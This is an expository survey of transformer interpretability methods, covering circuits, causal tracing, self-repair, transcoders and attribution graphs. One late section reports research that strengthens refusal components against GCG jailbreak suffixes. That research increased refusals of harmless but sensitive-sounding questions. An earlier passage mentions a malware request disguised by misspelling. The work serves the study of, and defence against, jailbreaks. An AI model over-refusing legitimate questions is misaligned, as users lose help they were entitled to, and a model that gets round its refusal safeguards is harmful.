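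For ablations, they averaged each head's output over prompts with the same template but three different names. Averaging over the task's own prompts would have kept the information that one name is repeated. They then worked backwards from the logits, looking for heads that affected the output, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads:

| Type | Number | Role in the example |
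|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Send a similar signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
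| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over when the name movers are gone |

Several tests support these roles. On average, 59% of the name movers' attention went to the correct name. The researchers also applied each name mover's value and output matrices to the stream at a name, and that name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time. For an average head, this happened less than 20% of the time.

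The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one about the repeated name's position and one about its identity. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts and found that the logit difference was roughly

2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × identity signal

Each signal is 1 when correct and −1 when inverted, and the identity signal is 0 for an unrelated name. The position signal matters more than the identity signal. With both signals inverted, the actual logit difference was −3.16, so the model favored the wrong name by about as much as it had favored the right one.

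With every head outside the circuit ablated, the model kept 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit failed a harder test, which checked whether it was complete. If the circuit contained everything that matters, removing some of its heads should affect it and the full model equally. For sets of heads selected by an automated search, their logit differences were up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The full model must therefore have other ways of doing the task.

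The account also covers only attention. The researchers left every feedforward network running. They found that removing any one of these networks, except the first, did little harm, but removing all of those after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. The 87% therefore reflects 26 heads working with 12 feedforward networks, whose role the study doesn't explain.

Later work examined how far the list of heads depends on the method. Zhang and Nanda patched whole head outputs, one at a time, and varied both how they corrupted the prompt and how they scored the result. They found at most one of the three name movers, whether they scored by probability or logit difference. They detected neither of the two main duplicate-token heads when they replaced a name, but detected one when they added random noise to the name's embedding. All the heads they detected belonged to the original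 circuit, so these results show that simple patching misses heads but don't contradict the roles in the table.

The measured success rate also depends on the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small got 79.7% of such prompts right in a new run. The 99.3% figure compares only the two names, so the gap probably comes from a stricter test in which the right name has to beat every other token.

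### Causal tracing with one sublayer severed

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to look for stored facts. They gave 1,000 factual prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and added noise to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle". They then restored the noise-free vectors at different layers and positions.

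The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feedforward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6, though attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

These scores can't show which route a restored state takes to affect the prediction, so Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a change. They restored a token's state at one layer but held the feedforward outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run, so later feedforward networks there could not respond to the repair. In the toy layer, the corresponding test restores a but keeps m at zero. The repair fails, leaving the logit at 2, because attention affects the logit only through the feedforward network.

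In GPT-2 XL, severing the feedforward networks removed most of the effect of restoring the lowest layers, but little of the effect of restoring higher ones. Severing attention did not produce this pattern. Meng and colleagues concluded that feedforward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the severing experiment on GPT-J and again found that severing attention had little effect at the subject's last token. GPT-J runs its sublayers in parallel, so the result doesn't depend on attention feeding into the feedforward network of the same layer. But restoring the earliest attention layers had a strong effect. The paper suggests that these layers combine the pieces of the subject's name.

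### What causal tracing locates

Meng and colleagues supported their account with ROME, a method that edits the weights of one middle-layer feedforward network to change the model's answer about a fact. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that tracing results don't predict where an edit will work.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J and compared each fact's tracing score at a layer with the success of an edit there. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing scores raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked well even in layers with low tracing scores, with average success above 96% at every tested layer except the last. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer's weights can override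 a fact, which is weak evidence that they stored it.

Hase and colleagues still regard tracing as a reasonable way to study where information is present during a run. But if a vector restores an answer, they argue, it doesn't follow that the weights that produced the vector contain the answer. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that a component may score highly in activation patching because it collects signals from earlier components, even if its own weights don't implement the ability being studied. They therefore replace a component's weights with those from a specialised version of the model while keeping the input the same.

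The type of corruption also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda replaced the random noise with another subject, using 145 pairs of factual prompts, and the peak in the middle feedforward layers of GPT-2 XL almost disappeared. The peak was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers they restored at once. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never normally reaches, but they don't claim that the original peak is an illusion. Restoring several layers together also produced sharper peaks than adding up the effects of single layers.

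Results from newer models are mixed. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeats the tracing on 17 models and presents four in detail, with 100 facts for each. Early feedforward outputs restored the most in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, but early attention outputs restored more in Qwen2.5 1.5B and a DeepSeek model distilled into Qwen's design.

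Severing attention in these two models barely reduced the effect, however. Choe and colleagues conclude that severing doesn't suppress attention enough, and they rely instead on an experiment that zeroes the outputs of five consecutive layers. But the restoring and severing results don't have to conflict, because restoring an output tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the answer, while severing tests whether it is necessary for the repair. If information can reach the prediction by two routes, either one can be sufficient without being necessary.

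Using a first-order estimate of patching, *Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds the two sites that Meng and colleagues described, at the subject and at the end of the prompt, in all the language models it tests. Both attention and feedforward sublayers contribute at each site. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which removes components instead of restoring them, finds that feedforward networks matter more than attention for factual tokens. Together, these studies support the view that feedforward networks are important for recalling facts, but not the stronger claim that attention only moves information about the subject and the answer between positions.

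Patching one place may not restore the answer for some behaviours. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) examined 60 cases per model in which a harmless rewording changed the answer. Patching repaired 43 cases in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper attributes the difference to redundant routes in Mistral and Qwen. In a separate test of the two sublayers, attention recovered more cases than the feedforward networks in Mistral (27 against 21), while the feedforward networks recovered more in Qwen.

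### Self-repair after an ablation

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started to raise the logit of the right name, including one negative name mover that had previously lowered it. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

McGrath and colleagues measured how ablating one sublayer changes the direct effects of all later sublayers in a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They ablated each sublayer by resampling, using 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated attention, the later sublayers included the feedforward network of the same layer. In one example, ablating attention in layer 18 made attention in layer 20 contribute more, and late feedforward networks, which normally lowered the top token's logit, lowered it less.

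In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The Chinchilla model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected makes models robust to missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text. They define

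self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in many late heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the prediction improved after the ablation.

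Part of the repair needs no response from any later sublayer. A head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the final state and, as in the earlier example of the frozen scale, increases the remaining logit. If S and S′ are the scales before and after the ablation, and nothing else responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

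Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the scale falls so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21 because the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restored about 30% of each head's direct effect on average, on the tokens where that effect was largest. They treat this figure as rough because they had to limit extreme ratios to between 0 and 100%. Zero ablation distorts the scale most. Zero-ablating one head in Pythia-160M shortened the final state on every token they examined, compared with 91% of tokens for resampling.

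Feedforward neurons account for another part of the repair. Suppose a head raises a logit by 1 and a later neuron responds to the head's output by lowering the logit by 0.7. The head's direct contribution is 1, but removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such erasing neurons in the last feedforward networks of several models. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but they varied from prompt to prompt.

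### Compensation that is already there

An erasing neuron opposes a component in every normal run. Ablating the component only removes what triggers this opposition, so the neuron doesn't need to detect that the component is missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that self-repair in general works this way.

They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons in steps. A strength of λ = 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 is the signal of the opposite statement. They measured the contribution of later neurons and other write directions to the verdict at each step and fitted a straight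 line:

contribution = own + γλ

A direction with negative γ counteracts the signal. For example, if own is 0.5 and γ is −0.8, the direction contributes −0.3 in the normal run and 0.5 when the signal is removed. An ablation would show an apparent repair of 0.8, even though the direction follows the same rule in both runs.

Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted the results at intermediate strengths left out of the fit, which is good evidence against a mechanism that turns on only after damage. But the directions were chosen for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not apply to other neurons or tasks.

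Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads and measured the logit of one token, while Ahmad and colleagues changed one or two neurons and compared two sets of answers. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

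In undamaged models, too, a layer can partly cancel the update of the layer before it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* found this in five of seven model families, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Most of the cancellation comes from feedforward networks, whose outputs partly cancel those of both the preceding attention sublayer and the preceding feedforward network. Enlarging one layer's update in the next layer's input strengthened the cancellation, and shrinking it weakened the cancellation. Self-repair in these families could therefore partly be a side effect of ordinary correction.

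Counterweights don't yet explain all of this compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one after another. Backup heads contributed more, and heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped suppressing it. The paper then kept the retrieval heads but cut their direct connections to selected later heads. This time the backup heads didn't contribute more, so they must respond at least partly to something that reaches them through other components. Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, so these heads may be doing their usual job when an earlier head hasn't done it.

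### When attribution and ablation disagree

Direct attribution can give a smaller or larger value than ablation. In the toy layer, attention contributes nothing directly to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by 1. Removing all three name movers in GPT-2 Small lowers the logit difference by only 5%, even though they contribute a lot to it directly. McGrath and colleagues found that the two measures were poorly correlated in all but the late layers, and that the direct contribution was usually larger than the effect of ablation.

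The source of a direct contribution can matter more than its size. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) studies how models find a relevant passage in a long text. Some heads raised the logit of the right answer using information from that passage, and removing them made the answers much worse. Other heads raised it about as much using information from elsewhere in the text, and removing them did no more harm than removing random heads.

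Direct attribution tends to include too many components when used for circuit discovery. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) examines transformers that find mathematical formulas for data. Its circuits built with direct attribution were consistently larger than those built with patching, and it found no principled threshold for deciding which components to leave out.

Direct attribution is still useful because it scores every component from a single run and describes the run that took place. It works best near the end of the model, where few later components can use or counteract an output. Ablation is better for predicting what will happen without a component, as long as the replacement resembles the change of interest. A small ablation effect doesn't show that the component contributed nothing in the normal run, because other components may have compensated for its removal.

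Path patching can often explain a disagreement. If a has a large total effect and a small direct one, holding m fixed shows how much of the difference passes through the same layer's feedforward network. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) combines the methods that need less compute by ranking heads with direct attribution and then ablating or patching selected groups together. It doesn't assume that the attribution scores add up to the intervention's effect, because final normalisation and later sublayers can both change the result.

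## What the residual-stream view offers the study of circuits

A circuit is a set of components that perform a task together, along with the connections between them, such as the 26 heads that GPT-2 Small uses to choose "Mary". A description of a circuit needs to include what each component reads from the stream and which later components use its output. Ablation and patching can show that a component matters without showing either of these. Wang and colleagues found the connections between the 26 heads by running the model on many altered prompts. A year earlier, Elhage and colleagues had shown that the transformer's additive structure lets researchers read some connections directly from the weights.

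### Virtual weights

The residual stream does no computation of its own. A head or neuron reads from it by multiplying the state by a matrix, and writes to it by multiplying its own result by another matrix and adding the product. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel. Whatever one component adds is available to every later component, including those many layers away.

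Suppose an early component has the internal result z and writes zW_out, and a later component reads the stream through W_in. If we ignore normalisation, the early component supplies this much of the later one's reading:

(z W_out) W_in = z (W_out W_in)

The product W_out W_in, called a virtual weight, acts like an ordinary weight matrix between the two components, although the model never stores it. In GPT-2 Small, a head's output matrix is 64 by 768 and a later head's key matrix is 768 by 64, so the virtual weight between them is only 64 by 64.

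The toy neuron writes along (2, 0). If the next layer contains a copy of it with the read direction (1, 1), the virtual weight is (2, 0) · (1, 1) = 2. The first neuron's activation is 0.5, so it adds 1 to the second neuron's sum. This direct contribution would be the same with twenty layers between them, because a virtual weight describes only the direct path.

### How heads combine

Elhage and colleagues applied this idea to small transformers that contain only attention. In a one-layer model of this kind, each head raises the logits of certain next tokens depending on the current token and one earlier token. For example, a head can raise "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". The weights explain why such a head must also mistakenly raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at". The earlier word "keep" determines which next tokens the head favors, and the current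 word only affects how strongly the head attends to "keep".

With two layers, heads can build on each other. Write x_i for the embedding at position i and a_i for what the first layer's heads added there. W_QK is a second-layer head's query matrix multiplied by the transpose of its key matrix. Leaving out position, normalisation and the division by √d_k, that head's attention score from position i to position j is

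(x_i + a_i) W_QK (x_j + a_j)ᵀ = x_i W_QK x_jᵀ + a_i W_QK x_jᵀ + x_i W_QK a_jᵀ + a_i W_QK a_jᵀ

The first term depends only on the two tokens. In the second, an earlier head has changed the query, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition. In the third, an earlier head has changed the key (K-composition), and in the fourth, earlier heads have changed both.

V-composition happens when a head copies something an earlier head wrote. The two heads then act like a single "virtual head", whose attention pattern is the product of their two patterns. For instance, two heads that each attend to the previous token together carry information forward two tokens.

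### The induction head

The main circuit in the two-layer models continues text that has appeared before. Take the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". Two heads can do this:

1. At "Sally", a previous-token head in the first layer attends to "Aunt" and writes a vector that encodes "Aunt" into the stream of "Sally".
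2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head in the second layer computes a query from the current token. Its key matrix reads what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at "Sally" matches the query.
3. The induction head attends to "Sally" and raises the logit of that token.

The second step is K-composition. Suppose the match adds 5 to the score of "Sally" and all other scores are zero. If every word and punctuation mark is one token, the prompt has 14 tokens, and softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 148 / (148 + 13) = 0.92. Without the previous-token head, each of the 14 tokens would get a weight of 0.07.

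Direct logit attribution at the last position assigns no contribution to the vector that the previous-token head wrote at "Sally", although the prediction depends on that vector. The induction head's attention pattern shows that the model copied "Sally", but not how the head found it.

Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, so they don't rely on ordinary word statistics. They also measured how strongly each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head, but a software bug distorted these measurements. The corrected figures still show K-composition with the previous-token head, and they show that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

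### Why the framework left out feedforward networks

Elhage and colleagues left feedforward networks out of their models because they had made much less progress in understanding them. The sum a neuron computes fits the framework because it splits exactly among the embedding and the heads, but researchers can't multiply weights through the non-linear function that follows. They would instead have to work out what each neuron responds to, and few neurons had a clear interpretation. The main exceptions, about 5% of the way through the model, responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

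Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that omitting feedforward networks from their analysis left a large gap. These networks hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads exchange information with them, so an attention-only analysis explains less than the remaining third. It can't explain attention's indirect effect through the feedforward network, F(x + a) − F(x).

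### Neurons as keys and values

Other researchers had already begun interpreting neurons one at a time. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed that a neuron's read direction (its key) detects a pattern in the text, and that its write direction (its value) raises the probability of tokens likely to come next.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a sample of 160 of the 65,536 feedforward neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, a graduate student looked for patterns in the 25 text beginnings that activated it most. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as texts ending in "substitutes". Neurons in later layers more often responded to topics, such as television shows.

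The evidence about write directions is weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each direction by the output matrix and compared the highest-ranked token with the actual next word in the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. In the upper layers they matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is still rare but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Neurons in the lower layers may write signals for later layers instead of predictions.

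Single neurons also rarely determine what a layer writes. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's whole output was not the top token of any single neuron. So even a complete list of what each neuron responds to wouldn't directly give the meaning of the feedforward term m.

### Recalling a fact

The causal tracing experiments described earlier suggested that feedforward networks retrieve facts and attention moves the results. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined these steps in more detail in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For each model, it used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple".

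The first experiment blocked the last position from attending to chosen tokens in several neighbouring layers. Blocking attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Information about the relation ("is owned by") therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

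They then decoded the state at the subject's last token and measured what proportion of the top 50 tokens occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", these tokens included "Marvel" and "Stark". The proportion rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for the average embedding of the subject's tokens in GPT-2 XL. They also set the output of one type of sublayer to zero for ten consecutive layers and found that early feedforward networks supplied most of this information.

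However, upper attention heads also extracted the right attribute from the subject's state in about 70% of predictions, and their weights often encoded the link between subject and attribute. For example, a head could receive a vector for "Beats Music" and write one for "Apple". In this account, feedforward networks enrich the subject's state, while attention moves information and selects from it. This division isn't universal, since Choe and colleagues found a larger role for early attention in Qwen-based models.

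### Transcoders

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated patterns, are hard to use in a circuit. A common explanation for them is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Researchers try to separate these features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to reconstruct a model's internal vectors from a few active features at a time.

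A sparse autoencoder describes a vector, but not how a feedforward network produced it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore trained a wider network, a transcoder, to imitate the feedforward network itself:

TC(u) = Σ over features k of ReLU(u · e_k + b_k) d_k + constant

Each feature k has a read direction e_k, a bias b_k and a write direction d_k, like a neuron. Training minimises

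‖FFN(u) − TC(u)‖² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first part makes the outputs match, and the second keeps most features inactive. Virtual weights then connect features in different layers. If feature i has activation f_i, it directly supplies

f_i × (d_i · e_j)

to the sum of a later feature j at the same position. The dot product is the same for every prompt, and only f_i changes. The formula also holds for ungated neurons, but far fewer transcoder features are active at once and their meanings are usually clearer.

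To test whether these weights are informative, the researchers tried to infer what features respond to without reading the text that activated them. For one GPT-2 Small feature, the connections involved semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons between academic citations, and the activating text confirmed this. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse-autoencoder features, so the two kinds were about equally interpretable.

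They also studied how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They kept only a few transcoder features or neurons in one late feedforward sublayer. With fewer than 24 units, features preserved more of the ability than neurons did. Adding the 24th feature made performance much worse, because it raised the logits of all years about equally. Even the full transcoder didn't match the original network.

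### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach to whole models with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer but can contribute to the feedforward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The estimate of layer l's feedforward term is

m_l ≈ Σ over features k that read at layer l or earlier of f_k w_k,l

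where w_k,l is the vector that feature k writes at layer l.

Cross-layer transcoders change what the split between layers means. A feature that reads at layer 3 can account for part of m_9, although layer 9's own neurons produced that vector in the real model. The benefit is a shorter explanation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version put them all in layer 1. But it also hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other from layer to layer. If the original model also has this loop, the simpler graph misrepresents it.

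The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the feedforward networks of the 18-layer model with transcoders, its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. They tested only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest predictions. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku.

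To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact version:

1. They freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scales from the original run.
2. They replace the feedforward networks with transcoder features.
3. They add the difference between the real and reconstructed feedforward outputs as fixed error terms.

This version reproduces the original outputs exactly on that prompt, and each feature's input is a sum of linear contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and errors. An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows. One graph shows how the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Attention heads carry information from each word to the end of the prompt, where features strengthen the signals for the right letters.

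In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, some features track the last digits while others track the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, which supports the idea that the model handles the last digit and the approximate size through separate routes.

Broader tests gave mixed results. A feature's influence on other features in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating that feature in the real model. The same disturbance had similar effects in both models one layer later (cosine about 0.8), but the effects diverged over further layers. An exact match on the original prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism.

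The error terms can also hide the reason for a model's behavior. When a user disguised a request for malware with odd spelling, almost all the graph's nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, which matters when the model's answer depends on one feature suppressing another.

### Explaining the attention patterns

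Freezing attention leaves out the most interesting part of some circuits. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Haiku's attribution graph shows that a "Sally" feature at the first mention raised the logit of "Sally" at the end. It doesn't show why the attention heads attended to that first mention, so in this case it explains less than the induction-head account from 2021.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restored part of the missing explanation. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the stream at every layer, which approximates each state as a sum of feature vectors v_s with activations f_s. The attention score then splits into pairs, one feature from the query position and one from the key position:

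score = Σ over pairs s, t of f_s f_t (v_s W_QK v_tᵀ) + terms for biases and errors

This is the same expansion used in Q- and K-composition, with features in place of embeddings and head outputs. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of these heads, Haiku predicted typical aunts' names instead of "Sally".

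The researchers had to change roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that other heads normally compensate for the changes, as in the self-repair experiments.

The method also revealed an unexpected circuit. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" because the two match, while another set responded to mismatches such as "red". Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Haiku didn't seem to recall the right color first and then compare it with the one in the question.

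Kamath and colleagues divide the connection between two features in adjacent layers into three parts, which run through attention, the feedforward network and the residual connection. The attention part also splits by head. But because they use autoencoders instead of transcoders, the feedforward part is no longer linear, and its value may hold only near the prompt being studied. The method also explains individual attention scores better than it explains the final attention weights. Softmax normalizes the scores across positions, so a low score elsewhere can matter as much as a high score at the chosen token, and researchers still have to search for such cases by hand.

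### A refusal circuit

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) used the split between heads and neurons to make models refuse harmful requests more reliably. They studied six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and compared prompts that differ in one word, such as "Explain how to make a bomb using everyday items" and the same sentence with "model" instead of "bomb".

They selected three kinds of components:

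- Detection heads attend more from the last token to the changed word when that word is harmful.
- Refusal heads write vectors that align with a "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's states while it answers harmful and harmless prompts.
- Safety neurons also write along the refusal direction, but belong to the feedforward networks.

Removing detection heads or safety neurons reduced the refusal heads' output along the refusal direction far more than removing random components did. The researchers then copied only the detection heads' outputs between the harmful and harmless prompts. In five models, copying harmless outputs into the harmful run closed 20 to 35% of the gap in the refusal heads' contribution, and the reverse copy closed 39 to 71%. In Llama 3, the figures were only 0.7% and 18%, so its refusals must depend largely on other routes. These experiments show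 that detection heads influence refusal heads, but they don't measure how much of that influence passes through the safety neurons.

The separate roles also follow partly from the selection method. Chu and colleagues argue that neurons can't detect which word is harmful because they can't compare tokens. But a neuron at the position of "bomb" could respond to that word directly, and a search based on attention patterns would never find it.

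For the practical test, they doubled the output weights of the top 3% of detection and refusal heads and multiplied those of the top 1% of safety neurons by 1.5. This required no training. The table shows the percentage of safe answers when attackers added text found by GCG, an automated search for wording that overcomes refusals.

| Model | Original | Detection heads | Refusal heads | Safety neurons | All three |
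|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 97 | 92 | 96 | 97 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55 | 68 | 75 | 70 | 95 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 79 | 65 | 66 | 87 |
| Guanaco 7B | 6 | 8 | 18 | 22 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 27 | 52 | 46 | 88 | 89 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53 | 91 | 88 | 91 | 100 |

Strengthening any one group helped in every model, but the most effective group varied. In Qwen2.5, strengthening the neurons alone produced almost the whole gain, while in Mistral, strengthening the detection heads helped most.

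The researchers then made the best combination for each model permanent and ran the attack again on the edited models. Chu and colleagues report that the average rate of safe answers rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, and that accuracy on four standard tests fell by 1.7 points. (Their results for individual models average to 70.7% and a drop of 2.0 points.)

Strengthening the components also increased refusals of harmless but sensitive-sounding questions by 6.5 to 16.7 percentage points in five of the six models. Mistral's refusal rate on these questions rose from 32% to 48%, though the researchers call the increases modest. Llama 2 refused fewer of them, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.6 to 18.4. The components clearly affect refusal, but strengthening them also affects other behaviour.

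### A crowded stream

The stream's coordinates have no built-in meaning. If we rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, all virtual weights would stay the same and so would the model's behaviour. Researchers say the stream has no privileged basis. Training can still make some coordinates special, as massive activations show, but a researcher can't assume that coordinate 17 represents anything in particular. Neurons and heads differ from these coordinates because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately and each head has its own attention pattern.

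The stream also has far fewer dimensions than components using it. GPT-2 Small has 48 neurons for every dimension, so their directions must overlap. In two dimensions, for example, three directions can be at most 120 degrees apart, so writing 1 along one of them produces a reading of −0.5 along each of the others. A bias can keep a neuron from responding to such small readings, but the overlap still appears in the virtual weights.

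Ameisen and colleagues found many large virtual weights between features that never activate together, so these weights have no effect on the model's normal behaviour. Weighting each connection by how often both features are active removes many of them, but it can also hide real inhibition, where one feature regularly prevents another from activating.

Components that erase earlier outputs cause another problem. Suppose one component adds 1 along some direction and an eraser later adds −0.9. The virtual weight from the first component to a reader near the end of the model is unchanged, but the reader receives only 0.1 along that direction. A researcher who examines only the connection between those two components would miss the erasure.

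### Are heads and feedforward networks the right units?

Some features don't belong to one sublayer. In the "DAG" example, heads write a signal for a letter and feedforward networks then strengthen it. The final signal is split between the attention and feedforward terms, although it has one meaning and later components read it as one vector. Dividing the signal between a and m may be the wrong way to describe what the model represents.

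Whole components can also be too broad. Ameisen and colleagues point out that large components play many unrelated roles across different texts, and they suspect that some attention behaviour is spread over several heads. Kamath and colleagues name heads by what they do on one prompt, but don't expect them to do only that on other prompts.

Features also have problems. Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that was active on all twelve prompts Haiku completes with "during", and larger transcoders tended to produce even narrower features. Barez and colleagues list instability between training runs as a known problem of sparse autoencoders, so two researchers can get different features from the same model. The advantage over neurons may also be small. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports its main finding in its title, although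 Ameisen and colleagues found their transcoder features clearly more interpretable than neurons.

The strongest practical argument for using heads and feedforward networks as units of analysis is that they exist in the model itself, so researchers can remove them, copy their outputs or scale their weights without first training an approximation. Even interventions on transcoder features work by changing the original model's feedforward outputs.

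In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found 122 heads in a 32-billion-parameter coding model that encode the next step of a task, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. When they copied these heads' outputs from a Python program into a C++ program, just before the model wrote that step, the model performed the same operation there about 87% of the time. The heads' outputs also gave much better descriptions of the upcoming step than the full attention output did, so the total attention term a would have been too coarse a unit.

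Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested whether the model needs these heads. The model could still do most of the tasks when only the 122 heads could read the task description in its upper two thirds. Performance also stayed largely intact when they blocked those 122 heads and left the rest alone, and it dropped sharply only when they blocked a larger set of 250. The 122 heads are therefore a good place to intervene, but they aren't the only part of the model that carries the goal.
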